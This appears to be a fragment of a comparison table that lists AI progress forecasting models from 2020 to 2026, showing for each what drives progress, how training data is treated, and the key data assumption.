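| Biological anchors (2020) | Compute and algorithms | Modelled as a requirement | Developers can get the data |
| Davidson (2023) | Effective compute | Implied by compute | The requirement inherited from the anchors can be met |
| Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) | Compute and algorithms | Modelled as a requirement | Enough text exists for the task |
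| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Effective compute | Implied by compute | New methods get past a shortage |
| Villalobos and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) | Past dataset growth and compute | Imposed as a limit | About 400 trillion effective tokens of public text |
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 (2024) | Compute | Imposed as a limit | Data is one of four constraints |
| Lifland and Jurkovic (April 2025) | Calendar time, adjusted for research speed-up | Absent | Past causes of progress continue |
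| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Training and experimental compute | Implied by compute | A steady balance of data and parameters |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) | Effective compute | Implied by compute | Data improves in proportion to algorithms |
| Lifland and colleagues (August 2026) | Effective compute, set by time horizon, uplift or revenue | Implied by compute | As in December 2025 |
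| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Observed research speed-up | Absent from the simple extrapolations, implied in the simulation | Useful tasks and feedback keep pace with research |
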